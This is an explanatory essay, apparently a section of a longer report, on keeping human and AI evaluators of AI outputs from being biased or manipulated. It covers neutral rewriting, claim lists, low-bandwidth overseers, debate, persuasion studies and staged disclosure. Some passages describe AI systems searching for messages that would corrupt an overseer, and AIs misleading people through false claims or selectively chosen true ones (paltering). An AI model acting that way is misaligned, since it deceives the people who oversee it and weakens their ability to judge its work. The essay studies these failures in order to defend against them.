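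The choice of rewriter can matter more than the differences in style it is supposed to remove. In another part of Priest's study, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each wrote 1,000 complaints in the 36 styles, following identical instructions. Priest estimated that, among versions of the same complaint, 47% of the variation in Jev's probability of awarding money came from which model wrote the version, and 1.6% came from effects of the assigned style that both models' versions shared. Most of the rest came from the wording of individual versions. An organiser who replaces the rewriter with a newer model could change many verdicts without changing the arguments.

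Certainty errors also take away information that an evaluator could use. In the earlier example of an AI with 50 firm and 50 tentative claims, checking the tentative ones found 25 errors and checking 50 at random found 15. Suppose a rewriter makes 60% of the tentative claims sound firm. The evaluator checks the 20 that still sound tentative and 30 of the 80 that sound firm, and finds about 17.5 errors. The rewriter has removed three-quarters of the benefit of the AI's honest hedging, even though it changed no numbers in the claims.

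In a debate, the same errors would favour the less careful side. If one AI writes "may reduce" and its opponent writes "reduces", a rewriter that changes "may reduce" to "reduces" hides the difference between them. An AI trained to win would then have less reason to hedge.

### Checking the rewriter's work

The easiest check is a program that compares the numbers and dates in the two texts. Priest ran one on the 36-style versions and found different dollar amounts in 0.3% of them and different years in 1.0%. Such a program can't detect a missing "may" or a change in who is blamed.

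Scores for overall similarity in meaning are no better at detecting changes in certainty. When Belem and colleagues had models deliberately raise or lower the certainty of scientific findings, the typical similarity between the original and altered sentences was close to 1. Van Nuenen relied on such scores to conclude that the rewritten stories kept their content. The stories' average scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for unrelated stories.

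Priest used two models as auditors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, neither of which had taken part in the rewriting or the decisions. They listed every difference between the original and the rewrite in amounts, dates, the order of events, responsibility, certainty, requests and similar matters. They marked a difference as material if it could reasonably lead a careful complaints handler to a different decision. In a sample of 150 plain rewrites, at least one auditor found a material change in 6.5%, and both did in 0.2%.

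Those two figures are far apart, and the true rate is uncertain. On the 36-style versions, Claude flagged 3.3% and GPT-5.2 flagged 11.7%. The two models gave the same verdict on 84.5% of them, mostly because both passed the great majority of texts. Their agreement scored 0.16 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even a low rate adds up over a long exchange. If 6.5% of rewrites contained a material change, independently of one another, a ten-message debate would have a 49% chance of containing at least one such change.

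Priest first tested the auditors on complaints with altered facts, and they caught 99% and 98% of the alterations. This was a sensible precaution, but the changes were large, such as a new bank error. An organiser who worries that rewriting changes how certain a claim sounds should also test auditors on rewrites that differ from the original by one hedge, and include some faithful rewrites to measure the false alarm rate.

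An automatic check can also reject bad rewrites before anyone reads them. Belem and colleagues suggest this as a remedy for certainty distortion. If each attempt at a sentence failed 40% of the time and the check caught every failure, three attempts would leave about 6% of sentences without an acceptable version. Real results would be worse, because some sentences are harder than others and the check would miss some errors. For sentences that keep failing, the rewriter could copy the original words that express how certain a claim is.

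The AI that wrote the original could also audit the rewrite, objecting to any sentence that misstates its claim, with a person or a third model ruling on each objection. The original AI would have a reason to overlook changes that help its case, such as a lost "may", so in a debate the opponent should have the same right to object. This proposal is untested, and it gives both AIs another chance to argue their case to whoever rules on the objections.

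Finally, the organiser can test the whole arrangement on questions with known answers by having evaluators judge some messages in the original wording and others after rewriting. This would measure accuracy, which Priest's data could not. Priest also advises organisations to keep every original on file for human reviewers. A calm rewrite of a desperate complaint can hide signs of distress, which some regulators expect companies to notice.

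## Showing only standardised claims

Unlike a list of standardised claims, a neutral rewrite still reads as an argument, with an order, an emphasis and sentences that connect its points.

### From a text to a list of claims

In the hospital example, a second AI reported the drug trial accurately but begged the committee to think of the families. To turn its message into claims, an organiser would probably have a language model pick out the statements that could be true or false, which removes the prayers and the plea. The model would split any sentence that contains more than one statement. It would then add whatever a reader needs to understand each statement alone, which researchers call decontextualisation. Finally, a person or another model would compare each claim with a source.

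| Words in the message | What a reader can't tell from those words alone | Standalone claim |
|---|---|---|
| "strokes hit 2.6% of patients who went without the drug" | How patients on the drug fared | In the drug's trial, strokes occurred in 2.0% of patients who took it and 2.6% of those who did not. |
| "it may reduce strokes" | What "it" is | The drug may reduce strokes. |
| "serious bleeding was more common" | In which patients, and by how much | In the drug's trial, serious bleeding occurred in 1.5% of patients who took it and 1.0% of those who did not. |

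A committee with such a list can spend its time on the claim that matters most. If one claim turns out to be false, the committee also knows which part of the message was wrong.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, extracted claims like these on a large scale. In their experiments, AI models tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed. GPT-4.1 then listed the specific factual claims in the AI's messages, leaving out opinions, advice and general rhetoric, and Gemini 3 Flash sorted them into six types. The first experiment produced about 30,000 claims. The researchers used the lists to study the conversations and never showed them to evaluators, but the lists give an idea of what an evaluator would receive.

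| Type of claim | Share | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Specific fact | 47.4% | The Apollo flag had a rod along its top edge. |
| Background that settles nothing | 24.1% | Kennedy and Oswald went to the same hospital. |
| General or vague | 15.2% | Most evidence for aliens at Area 51 is hard to verify. |
| Moral or political | 6.2% | Allowing such an attack would be among the biggest crimes in US history. |
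| Inference | 4.1% | A fake moon landing would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for 50 years. |
| What counts as evidence | 2.9% | A motive is not evidence. |

Almost a quarter of the claims settle nothing by themselves. The AI presumably mentioned the hospital for a reason, perhaps to explain a coincidence, but the extracted claims leave that reason out. Few of the claims are inferences, even though the AI was arguing throughout. The researchers had asked for factual claims, and much of an argument's reasoning lies in words such as "so" and "because", which connect claims.

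Some of the extracted claims can't be understood on their own either. One gives a maximum temperature for "the steel" without saying which steel. A reader who knows the theories about the attacks of 11 September 2001 will probably guess that the steel came from the World Trade Center. An extractor could add the building and the date, but the original sentence did not contain those facts, and the extractor could get them wrong.

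Checking the claims introduces new errors. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had a model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. On a subset, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. That is good enough to compare large groups of claims, but a committee relies on single verdicts. A checker that gets 90% of its verdicts right, with independent mistakes, has a 28% chance of judging all the claims in a list of 12 correctly.

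### Lost conditions and missing links

A qualification can apply to a whole message but appear in it only once. For example, an AI might mention at the start that a trial enrolled only patients under 75. Unless the extractor repeats this condition in every claim about the trial, a hospital that mostly treats older people may apply the results to patients the trial excluded. Models can also change how certain a claim sounds when they restate it, as Belem and colleagues found with paraphrases.

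Splitting an argument into separate claims also hides bad reasoning. The message might state that patients on the drug had fewer strokes, that many of the hospital's patients are at risk of stroke, and that the hospital should therefore adopt the drug. A checker would pass the first two statements and skip the recommendation because it isn't a factual claim, so nobody would examine whether it follows from them.

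An organiser can fix this by requiring each step to appear as a separate claim. Here the claim might read, "A drug that prevents six strokes per thousand patients is worth adopting if it does no comparable harm." The committee can't confirm this in a database, but they can see from its condition that they should next ask whether the drug does comparable harm. The drawbacks are that the list gets longer and that judging a step takes more skill than looking up a percentage.

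Even a careful check of every step can mislead an evaluator about whether the conclusion is true. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe pilot debates about maths problems in which models reached the right final answer through nonsensical steps. This happened even with olympiad problems from the previous few months, which makes it less likely that the models had memorised the answers. An evaluator who rejected every answer with a false step would have rejected many right ones.

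### An overseer who reads only a few words

Christiano's scheme, in which copies of one careful person divide up a hard problem, sets a much stricter limit to keep corrupting messages from spreading. A copy may read only inputs from a fixed, finite set, whether the input is the original question or an answer from another copy. It can pass other material along without looking at it. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders calls a copy under this limit a "low-bandwidth overseer".

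Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ would probably be unsafe. Specifying one input takes about 27 bits for the smaller set and about 100 bits for the larger one. Saunders converts these sizes into familiar units.

| Kind of input | About 10⁸ possibilities | About 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
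| Any words from a 10,000-word vocabulary | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Typical English allows more words because ordinary sentences are predictable, so each word carries less information.

The size of the set matters because an AI trying to corrupt the overseer will search for the worst message it can send. Suppose, for illustration, that one message in 10¹⁵ would corrupt a careful person. If the messages in a set of 10⁸ are no more dangerous than average, the chance that any of them is corrupting is about one in ten million. A set of 10³⁰ would contain about 10¹⁵ corrupting messages, and a capable AI might find one.

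A small set can also be inspected. Christiano planned to use various techniques to verify that nothing in the set could corrupt the overseer. At one minute per input, about 830 people working full time could read all 10⁸ inputs in a year, but 10³⁰ inputs would be far too many for people to read.

A standardised form can fit within the smaller limit. If the hospital's form offers 100 medical outcomes, three directions of change, 1,000 sizes of effect and five degrees of certainty, it allows 1.5 million different claims. But an overseer who reads two of these claims together could face more than two trillion combinations, and five claims could produce more than 10³⁰. Weighing strokes against bleeding takes at least two claims, so even this comparison would have to be split into smaller questions.

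The main objection is that such an overseer would be too weak. Saunders points out that with a finite set of inputs, someone could write down the overseer's response to each one and replace the overseer with a lookup table. If a huge collaboration of such tables couldn't do a task, low-bandwidth overseers couldn't do it either. People also rely on knowledge they can't put into words and use only when they see a whole task, so a translator who sees two words at a time can't use most of it.

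Christiano accepted that the overseer would do some tasks, including translation, worse than a person, but thought it could learn to use outside help safely, such as human translators. This matters because his scheme is meant to match the abilities of existing machine-learning methods that lack its safeguards. If it falls far short, developers have a strong reason to use those methods instead. In a later discussion, one researcher thought a low-bandwidth overseer was unlikely to be competitive and preferred to filter out strange inputs.

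Christiano replied to this kind of objection with a game about images. One player claims that a picture shows a cat because it has pointed ears. If the other player disputes this, the first makes a simpler claim, such as that two lines meet at a certain angle, and they continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest player could win quite easily. This is encouraging, but three rounds is very little evidence. Disputes about images also come down to pixels, whereas a dispute over whether a stroke is worse than a bleed doesn't come down to anything a judge can look up.

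Saunders wrote that he had become more nervous about whether the scheme would work. He also noted that, with a low-bandwidth overseer, people would first have to work out how to reason explicitly in tiny steps, including about ethics and other hard philosophical questions. The AI would learn from those steps instead of learning to reason as people do.

### Word limits and verified quotations in AI debates

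Debate experiments have restricted judges far less. In an influential one from 2024, two AI models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it, while the judge could not see the story. The debaters could quote from it, and a program marked each quotation as verified if the words appeared there. The judge could therefore trust the verified quotations, but had to evaluate the arguments around them itself.

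The researchers also set a strict word limit, because AI judges favoured longer arguments. The system discarded any draft that exceeded it and generated another. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 76% after hearing one adviser and 60% with no help. The models are now old, but the experiment's problems with quotations are still instructive. AI judges tended to believe unverified quotations despite warnings, until the researchers changed the instructions. When the researchers read debates that ended in the wrong answer, they blamed about two-thirds of them on the honest side's poor choice of quotations. A program that confirms a passage is genuine can't show that the debater chose the passage that matters.

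Newer results suggest that debates can be much shorter. Elasky and colleagues had a stronger model answer programming and logic problems and a weaker model judge whether each answer was right. In some runs, the stronger model defended its answer unopposed. In others, a second copy of the stronger model also assessed the answer and could argue against it. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which weights performance on right and wrong answers equally, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly.

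Adding the critic raised this score by 14 to 16 percentage points in three of the five model pairs and made no real difference in the other two. In the three pairs that benefited, removing every speech after the critic's first one had no measurable effect, and judges reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time.

A single objection can be enough for a judge to reject a wrong program. In one example, a program had to decide whether a tree (a branching network of points) with certain properties could exist. The judge tried only the supplied examples and accepted the program. The critic then objected that the program's minimum was too low and gave a small case, with three points and a required total of three, where the true minimum is five. The judge could check this case without being able to write the program itself, and it rejected the program.

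Short objections don't help a judge that ignores them. In another case, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when its input was zero, but the judge's table of checks listed a special rule for zero that the program did not have, and the judge accepted the answer. For one of the pairs that did not benefit, Elasky and colleagues found signs of independent checking in 82% of the judge's correct verdicts when it heard only a defence, 31% when it heard a full debate, and 16% when it heard only the critic's first speech. This judge seems to have summarised the objection instead of checking it, so giving it less to read did not make it check more.

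The judges in these experiments always saw the whole problem and answer. The results therefore support cutting later rounds of argument, but they don't show that a judge could manage with only a list of claims. A judge can also test a program or the answer to a logic puzzle, but many real decisions can't be tested this way.

### How much persuasion comes from factual content

Recent experiments suggest that showing only a plain list of claims would not remove most of an AI's influence, because emotional language and a warm manner are not the main source of that influence. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models, which tried to change their opinions. Each model received one of eight instructions at random, such as to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to provide facts and evidence.

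The instruction to provide information worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals did worse than both. Across all conditions, the number of factual claims per conversation accounted for 44% of the variation in how persuasive the AI was, and for 75% among models that developers had already trained extensively. The researchers did not directly assign the number of claims, so some of this relationship may reflect other differences between the conditions.

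Claims also tended to be less accurate when the AI made more of them. When told to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under the other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, the AI made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, or about 6.6 false or doubtful claims. In the average set-up, it made 5.6 claims and 16.0% were inaccurate, or about 0.9 false or doubtful claims.

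Falsehood itself does not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. A fact-checker that removed the false claims might therefore reduce an AI's influence only because fewer claims would remain.

A year later, some of the same researchers tested whether AI could beat expert persuaders (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the topics and research them in advance. The AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Because the AI averaged 294 words per reply and the debaters 54, the researchers also tested an AI that had to write about as briefly and slowly as a person. By then the debaters had been coached and had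 practised against the AI. Against them, the unrestricted AI led by 4.1 points and the restricted AI had no lead.

The restriction cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, but it reduced the persuasive effect by only about 30%. The AI made fewer claims and replied more slowly at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The AI also used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, and allowing for emphasis and hedging did not reduce its lead, so deleting phrases like "without doubt" from its messages would probably have made little difference.

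Participants judged accuracy poorly, as the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. But among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

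The first experiment in *Just the Facts* comes closest to testing neutral claims, because it removed parts of a persuasive conversation one at a time. Its 1,290 participants rated their confidence in a conspiracy theory from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the AI.

| Change to the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform and not persuade | 11.6 |
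| AI told to be as brief as possible | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

When told to inform, the AI made far less effort to build rapport, but its use of evidence was almost unchanged and the effect on belief stayed the same. The brief version used about half the words and two-thirds of the claims. Only the conversations without evidence did much worse, keeping about a third of the original effect. In a second experiment, belief fell by 1.4 points in a control group that talked about an unrelated subject. If about 1.4 points of every fall in the table are unrelated to the AI's arguments, then evidence and reasoning account for roughly three-quarters of the rest.

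The experiment could not detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, so a warm manner may still have had a small effect. The instruction removed facts, sources and reasoning together, so the researchers can't tell how much each contributed. A live conversation may not be necessary, since Costello and colleagues found in the second experiment that a single written message tailored to the participant kept an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

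In this case, persuasion by facts was mostly good, because the AI was arguing against theories that were probably false. A hospital committee would also want good evidence to change its mind. But if a restriction leaves the evidence in place, an AI can still mislead by choosing which evidence to present.

### Misleading with true claims

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested how far accurate claims can mislead. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. GPT-4o was allowed to lie in one experiment and instructed to make accurate and truthful arguments in another. A fact-checking model judged 91% of the theories false.

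| Instruction to GPT-4o | False claims when arguing for the theory | Rise in belief when arguing for it | Fall in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May lie | 22.8% | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Must use accurate arguments | 5.9% | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |

The truth requirement reduced the AI's ability to promote the theories by more than 60% and barely affected its ability to debunk them. Part of this reduction came from the roughly 15% of cases in which the AI did not argue for the theory, often because it ended up arguing against it after starting to list accurate facts. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the effect it had when it could lie.

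Paltering is using true statements to persuade people of something false. An AI can emphasise suggestive facts, leave out the context that explains them, or place two true statements side by side so that the reader infers a connection. Each claim would pass a fact-checker. In a later experiment with newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims about 41% of the time when promoting a theory and raised belief by 23 points, while Gemini 3 Pro made them about 89% of the time and raised belief by 16. The models differ in many ways, but one AI can evidently be more persuasive than another while making false claims less often.

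The claim lists in this research also left out much of what the AI wrote. The conversations averaged about 35 claims, many of them context, hedging or commentary, and the researchers kept about 12 that were concrete, checkable and relevant to the theory. This is sensible for measuring accuracy, but an evaluator who saw only those 12 might miss the context that would have revealed the paltering.

Correcting participants afterwards worked well. Those who had heard GPT-4o, which was permitted to lie, promote a theory were told that it had misled them, and a second AI conversation then rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 15.4 points, to slightly below where it had started. But correcting false claims helps little when the claims are true and the problem is what the AI left out.

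### What an opposing side or a required answer adds

The hospital committee could receive a list like this from an AI that wants the drug adopted:

- In the drug's trial, strokes occurred in 2.0% of patients who took it and 2.6% of those who did not.
- The drug may reduce strokes.

Both claims are true, neutral and careful about certainty, but together they mislead because they leave out the bleeding risk. The trial also found five more serious bleeds per thousand patients, and nothing on the list would prompt the committee to ask about them. If a typical bleed is more than 1.2 times as bad as a typical stroke, the drug does more harm than good.

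An opposing AI has a reason to supply the missing claim. In the earlier calculation, when the advocate didn't mention side effects, there was still a chance of about 28% that the drug had a serious one. If there is also an opponent who would mention it 90% of the time, and neither side mentions a side effect, the chance falls to about 4%. If the opponent knows about only half of all side effects, the chance falls only to about 18%. The opponent's usefulness therefore depends on its access to the trial.

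In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, participants became more accurate after a debate but not after hearing a single adviser. They could question the AI between rounds in both versions, so the chance to ask for more was evidently not enough to protect them from one-sided advice. The researchers also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and whether they were right. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Participants scored 0.335 after hearing one adviser and 0.231 after a debate, so those with a single adviser would have scored better by always saying 50%. The benefit of debate over a single adviser was large for people with mainstream views about COVID-19, but for sceptics it was about five points of accuracy, which was not statistically significant.

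An organiser without an opposing AI can use the form to ask for facts that an AI might leave out. One line could require "the most serious known harm, with rates for treated and untreated patients". Fact-checking would miss a harm that an AI simply didn't mention, but an empty line alerts the committee, and "none known" is a false claim that a checker can catch if a harm is known. This works only for omissions the organiser anticipates. A more general line, such as "the fact most likely to change the committee's decision", covers more cases, but the answers would be harder to prove wrong.

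Limiting the number of claims creates a similar problem. Longer lists seem to persuade more, and giving each side the same number of claims removes that advantage. But with room for only two claims, an honest adviser might also leave out the bleeding, and a reader couldn't tell that adviser from a dishonest one. Requiring lines for benefits and harms avoids this, and each side can use its remaining claims as it likes.

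The opponent's contribution can also be a standardised claim, since the bleeding figures fit in one sentence. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that one good objection can provide most of the benefit of a debate if the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checks the objection. The committee would still have to open the trial report to confirm the two percentages and see what else the trial measured.

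## Revealing the hidden information in stages

An evaluator who never learns the source, the side or the original wording cannot use any information they contain. Staged disclosure hides them only at first. The evaluator judges the restricted material and records a verdict and a confidence level. The organiser then reveals what was hidden, and the evaluator records any change and the reason for it.

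Suppose the hospital committee reads the good neutral rewrite of the second AI's message, which includes the figures for strokes and bleeding, and votes against the drug with 60% confidence. The organiser then reveals that the hospital had told this AI to argue for adoption. The committee might raise its confidence to 70%, since an advocate has no motive to exaggerate the bleeding. If the committee instead switched to adoption after learning the system's name, it would have to explain in writing why the name outweighs five extra bleeds per thousand patients.

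The first stage should hide labels but keep the evidence visible. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that AI judges reached a balanced accuracy of at most 0.587 without the reference document, where guessing gives 0.5, and at least 0.775 with it. The committee would therefore need the trial report from the start.

### Forensic examiners who study the trace first

A fingerprint examiner compares a mark from a crime scene, which may be smudged, with a clean print from a suspect. An examiner who has already seen the clean print may start to find its features in the smudges. Linear sequential unmasking guards against this. As *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes it, examiners study the mark alone and write down its distinctive features before they see the suspect's print. The procedure limits what they may change after that, and they must document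 each change.

Forensic scientists proposed an early version of staged unmasking for DNA in a 2008 letter, *Sequential Unmasking*, because DNA analysts often have to interpret ambiguous samples. By then, the FBI had wrongly linked an American lawyer, Brandon Mayfield, to the 2004 Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint. According to Itiel Dror's *Biased and Biasing*, an official inquiry pointed to circular reasoning in that case, and the FBI laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach at least partly in response.

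In *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, Dror and Kukucka (2021) extended the idea to expert decisions in general, arguing that the same information in a different order can lead to a different decision. Under LSU-E, experts examine the evidence itself first, then other relevant information, starting with the least biasing and most objective items. The hospital committee would see the trial figures first, then the AI's recommendation, and finally the system's name.

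*Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a fingerprint service that shows examiners the reference print only after they have analysed the mark. The service's database software gives each candidate print a similarity score, which can bias the comparison. The service is considering removing the scores and shuffling the candidates, but the paper calls for more research first.

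Researchers have tested the bias much more than the remedy. A review cited in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* counted 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines that showed confirmation bias, the tendency to find what one expects. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports an experiment in which participants compared a perpetrator's face with three possible matches. They saw more resemblance in whichever candidate had been randomly labeled as having committed similar crimes or received a high score from the facial recognition software. All the candidates were presumably innocent, yet 57% of participants in the crime-history task and 74% in the score task identified one as the perpetrator. Some of these participants would have done so even without the false details.

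It is hard to find a controlled comparison between examiners who follow the whole sequence and examiners who don't. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) offers a worksheet for applying the method. CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, says the worksheet should "in theory" help judges and juries see whether and how an examiner's opinion changed. That expectation is reasonable, but it concerns transparency, not accuracy.

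### Anonymous proposals for Hubble time

Astronomers compete for observing time on the Hubble Space Telescope by sending proposals to the Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), which convenes panels to rank them. *Doling out Hubble time with dual-anonymous evaluation* (Strolger and Natarajan, 2019) reports that from 2001 to 2012, 23% of proposals led by men succeeded, compared with 19% of those led by women. University of Colorado Boulder (2020) reports the same rates from an analysis of 15,545 applications, 3,533 of them led by women.

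In 2017 STScI invited Stefanie Johnson, a management researcher, and her student Jessica Kirk to watch the panels. They found no gender bias in the grades that reviewers submitted beforehand, but the usual gender gap appeared in the final results. Reid reports in *Hubble Cycle 26 TAC and Anonymous Peer Review* that almost half of the discussions focused at least partly on the people involved.

STScI began hiding proposers' names from reviewers in 2018. Proposers describe their earlier work in the third person, and a staff member in the room can stop any discussion of who they are. Astronomers worried that an unqualified team might submit an attractive but impossible project, so the institute added a second stage. After a panel has fixed its ranking, it sees the names and expertise of the teams it has recommended.

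The reveal can do little to change the outcome. Under the rules in STScI's *HST Anonymous Proposal Reviews*, a panel can only flag a proposal for rejection, by majority vote and with written reasons. The director then decides whether to reject it, and no lower-ranked proposal may take its place. The panel therefore can't use the second stage to promote a famous colleague or help a favourite by removing a rival, but it also can't rescue a borderline proposal from an outstanding team.

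NASA has a similar rule for many of its research grants. According to NASA's *Dual Anonymous Peer Review (DAPR)*, panels check a team's qualifications only after finalising their ratings, which they may not then change. A few programmes where a good idea is not enough, such as those that build flight hardware, can use a fuller assessment of the team, which the official who selects the projects considers alongside the rating of the science.

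The first anonymous Hubble round reversed the gap between women and men:

| Round | Proposals led by women | Proposals led by men |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, names shown (medium and large proposals) | 6 of 46 succeeded (13%) | 29 of 121 succeeded (24%) |
| 2018, names hidden | 12 of 138 succeeded (8.7%) | 28 of 351 succeeded (8.0%) |

If one fewer woman had succeeded in 2018, the two rates would have been equal. Competition was also much stronger that year, and Reid thinks it is too early to draw broad conclusions.

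The later data cover more years but still lack a control group. Watkins (2024), in *HST Cycle 32*, reports an average gender gap of 5 percentage points before the change and 1 point after it. Her average for new proposers rises from 6% to 30%. These figures seem to be their share of successful project leaders, because STScI's *HST Cycle 33* (2025) reports that 41 of that year's 136 successful leaders, or 30%, were leading a Hubble project for the first time.

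In *Dual-anonymization yields promising results for reducing gender bias*, Johnson and Kirk (2020) found that male reviewers rated women's proposals significantly worse than men's before the change but not afterwards. They also found that women did significantly better in the five rounds after "the changes" than in 11 earlier ones. STScI had completed only two fully anonymous rounds by then, so the five must include rounds in which it had only made names less prominent.

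Some of these gains may have other explanations. Donahue, in *Dual Anonymous Proposal Review*, suggests that teams may once have named a well-known member as leader to improve their chances, and stopped when names no longer helped. If so, the rise in new leaders would partly reflect a change in whom teams name as leader. She also notes that women who earned their doctorates before 2000 did no better under anonymous review, and perhaps worse. *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024) reports that gender outcomes at XMM-Newton, a European X-ray telescope whose reviewers still see names, are comparable to Hubble's with names hidden, and finds no strong case for switching.

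At NASA, success rates barely changed for research universities but more than doubled for smaller colleges and other institutions that rarely win its grants. The comparison covers about 4,500 proposals before the new procedure and 1,000 after it, with few from the smaller institutions. 80% of surveyed reviewers agreed that the procedure had improved the quality of review. None of these figures measure whether the chosen projects produced better science.

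The second stage has had almost no effect on who was selected. Most panels in 2018 declined to look at the teams, though according to Watkins panels must now spend about 20 minutes on the expertise statements. Donahue writes that the check "rarely (if ever?)" changes the outcome. One reason may be that, as NASA argues, a team able to write an excellent proposal can usually carry it out. An organiser can't assume the same of AI, because a system that writes an excellent argument may still be wrong.

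### Orchestras that take the screen down

Most orchestras also reveal the candidates in the last round, where they choose whom to hire, but with none of Hubble's restrictions.

The earlier screened rounds still protect a player's chance of reaching the final. Suppose prejudice halves a woman's chance of success in each of three unscreened rounds, compared with an equally good man's. With no screens, her chance of winning the job is an eighth of his. With screens in the first two rounds it is half, and only a screen in every round makes their chances equal. But a conductor who would never hire a woman could reject every female finalist, and then the earlier screens would not affect who gets the job.

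Seeing the finalists can also help a committee, for example by letting it consider their ensemble experience. For full staged disclosure, an orchestra could keep the screen up while the committee ranks the finalists, then take it down and require a written reason for any change to the ranking. A determined conductor could still overrule the committee, but there would be evidence of what was overruled.

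### Marking the wording, or asking a second evaluator

An organiser can also keep a message intact and mark its loaded wording. In the first AI's message to the hospital, a marker might note that the message gives no evidence for "without doubt", and flag the sentence about delay as both pressure and an unsupported claim. The committee can see the original words, so it can overrule the marker.

But the committee still reads the pressuring language when it is marked. In experiments by Dokme and colleagues, an instruction to ignore emotional language worked less well than neutralising the text. Marking is more like the instruction than like neutralising, so it may work best as a second stage, after the evaluator has judged a plain version.

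The organiser can also give the plain version to one evaluator and the original to another, then compare their verdicts. Evaluators often disagree about identical texts, so the organiser first needs to know how often. Suppose two evaluators who read the same version disagree on 20% of messages, and two who read different versions disagree on 28%. Roughly five in seven of the disagreements between versions would have happened even if both evaluators had read the same one. A disagreement is a reason to look at the message again, but it doesn't establish whether the wording misled anyone or which verdict is right.

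The second evaluator should not see the first verdict. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a doctor checked AI judgments about clinical notes. The paper calls the doctor's answer an "endorsement" if the AI's verdict was on the screen and a "measurement" if it was not, and it labels every rate it reports with one of these terms.

### A paired test with known answers

To find out whether hiding the source helps, an organiser can collect AI outputs on questions with known answers and have evaluators judge each output with and without the source label. People will remember an output they have already judged, so each person should see only one version of it, chosen at random. An AI judge can see both versions because it can start afresh each time. The organiser should report accuracy separately for reliable sources and for misleading ones, such as a trusted system instructed to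 defend a wrong answer. The figures below are invented.

| Source | Evaluators right, source hidden | Evaluators right, source shown | Effect of showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 75% | 85% | +10 points |
| Misleading | 65% | 50% | −15 points |

In this example, hiding the source improves accuracy only if more than 40% of outputs come from misleading sources. A test with equal numbers of outputs from misleading and non-misleading sources would show a gain of 2.5 percentage points. If only 10% of outputs in real use came from misleading sources, hiding the source would lower accuracy by 7.5 points, so an organiser who relied on the pooled test result could choose the wrong policy.

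A third group of evaluators could use staged disclosure, recording verdicts before and after seeing the hidden information. The method works if their final accuracy comes close to 85% for reliable sources and 65% for misleading ones. The same design can test hiding the side or rewriting the text.

A published test that reports all four of these accuracies for AI outputs is hard to find, though one may exist. Choi and colleagues' debates come close, but their agents were copies of one model, so they were equally reliable.

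*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) uses the paired half of the design. Seven AI models scored stored answers to 58 questions, first without the writer's name and then with it. The paper reports negligible effects on factual questions and larger ones on some political topics. The study is a small pilot, and its evidence is weak. Of the 36 combinations of judge and writer listed for two broad categories of question, three pass the usual 5% threshold for significance, and chance alone would produce about two. The study also measured changes in scores without testing whether the named or the anonymous scores were more accurate.

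Pardasani and Singh also built a system that locks a score before the reveal. The judge combines the score with a secret random string, turns them into a code that nobody can feasibly reverse, and publishes the code on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. After the writer's name appears, the judge publishes the score and the string, and anyone can confirm that they produce the same code. This proves that the judge didn't change the score after the official reveal but, as Pardasani and Singh acknowledge, not that the judge hadn't already recognised the writer's style. They did not test whether the lock reduces bias.

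### Ignoring the first verdict, or clinging to it

Staged disclosure depends on evaluators giving the right weight to both their first verdict and the new information. Suppose an evaluator who starts from even odds reads an unlabelled answer and thinks it 60% likely to be right. The organiser then reveals that the source is right 90% of the time on such questions. If the evaluator's reading and the source's record are independent evidence, the answer is now about 93% likely to be right. If the evaluator had first thought it 40% likely, the figure would be about 86%. An evaluator who ignores the first verdict will answer 90% in both cases, and one who gives the new information too little weight may stay close to 60% or 40%.

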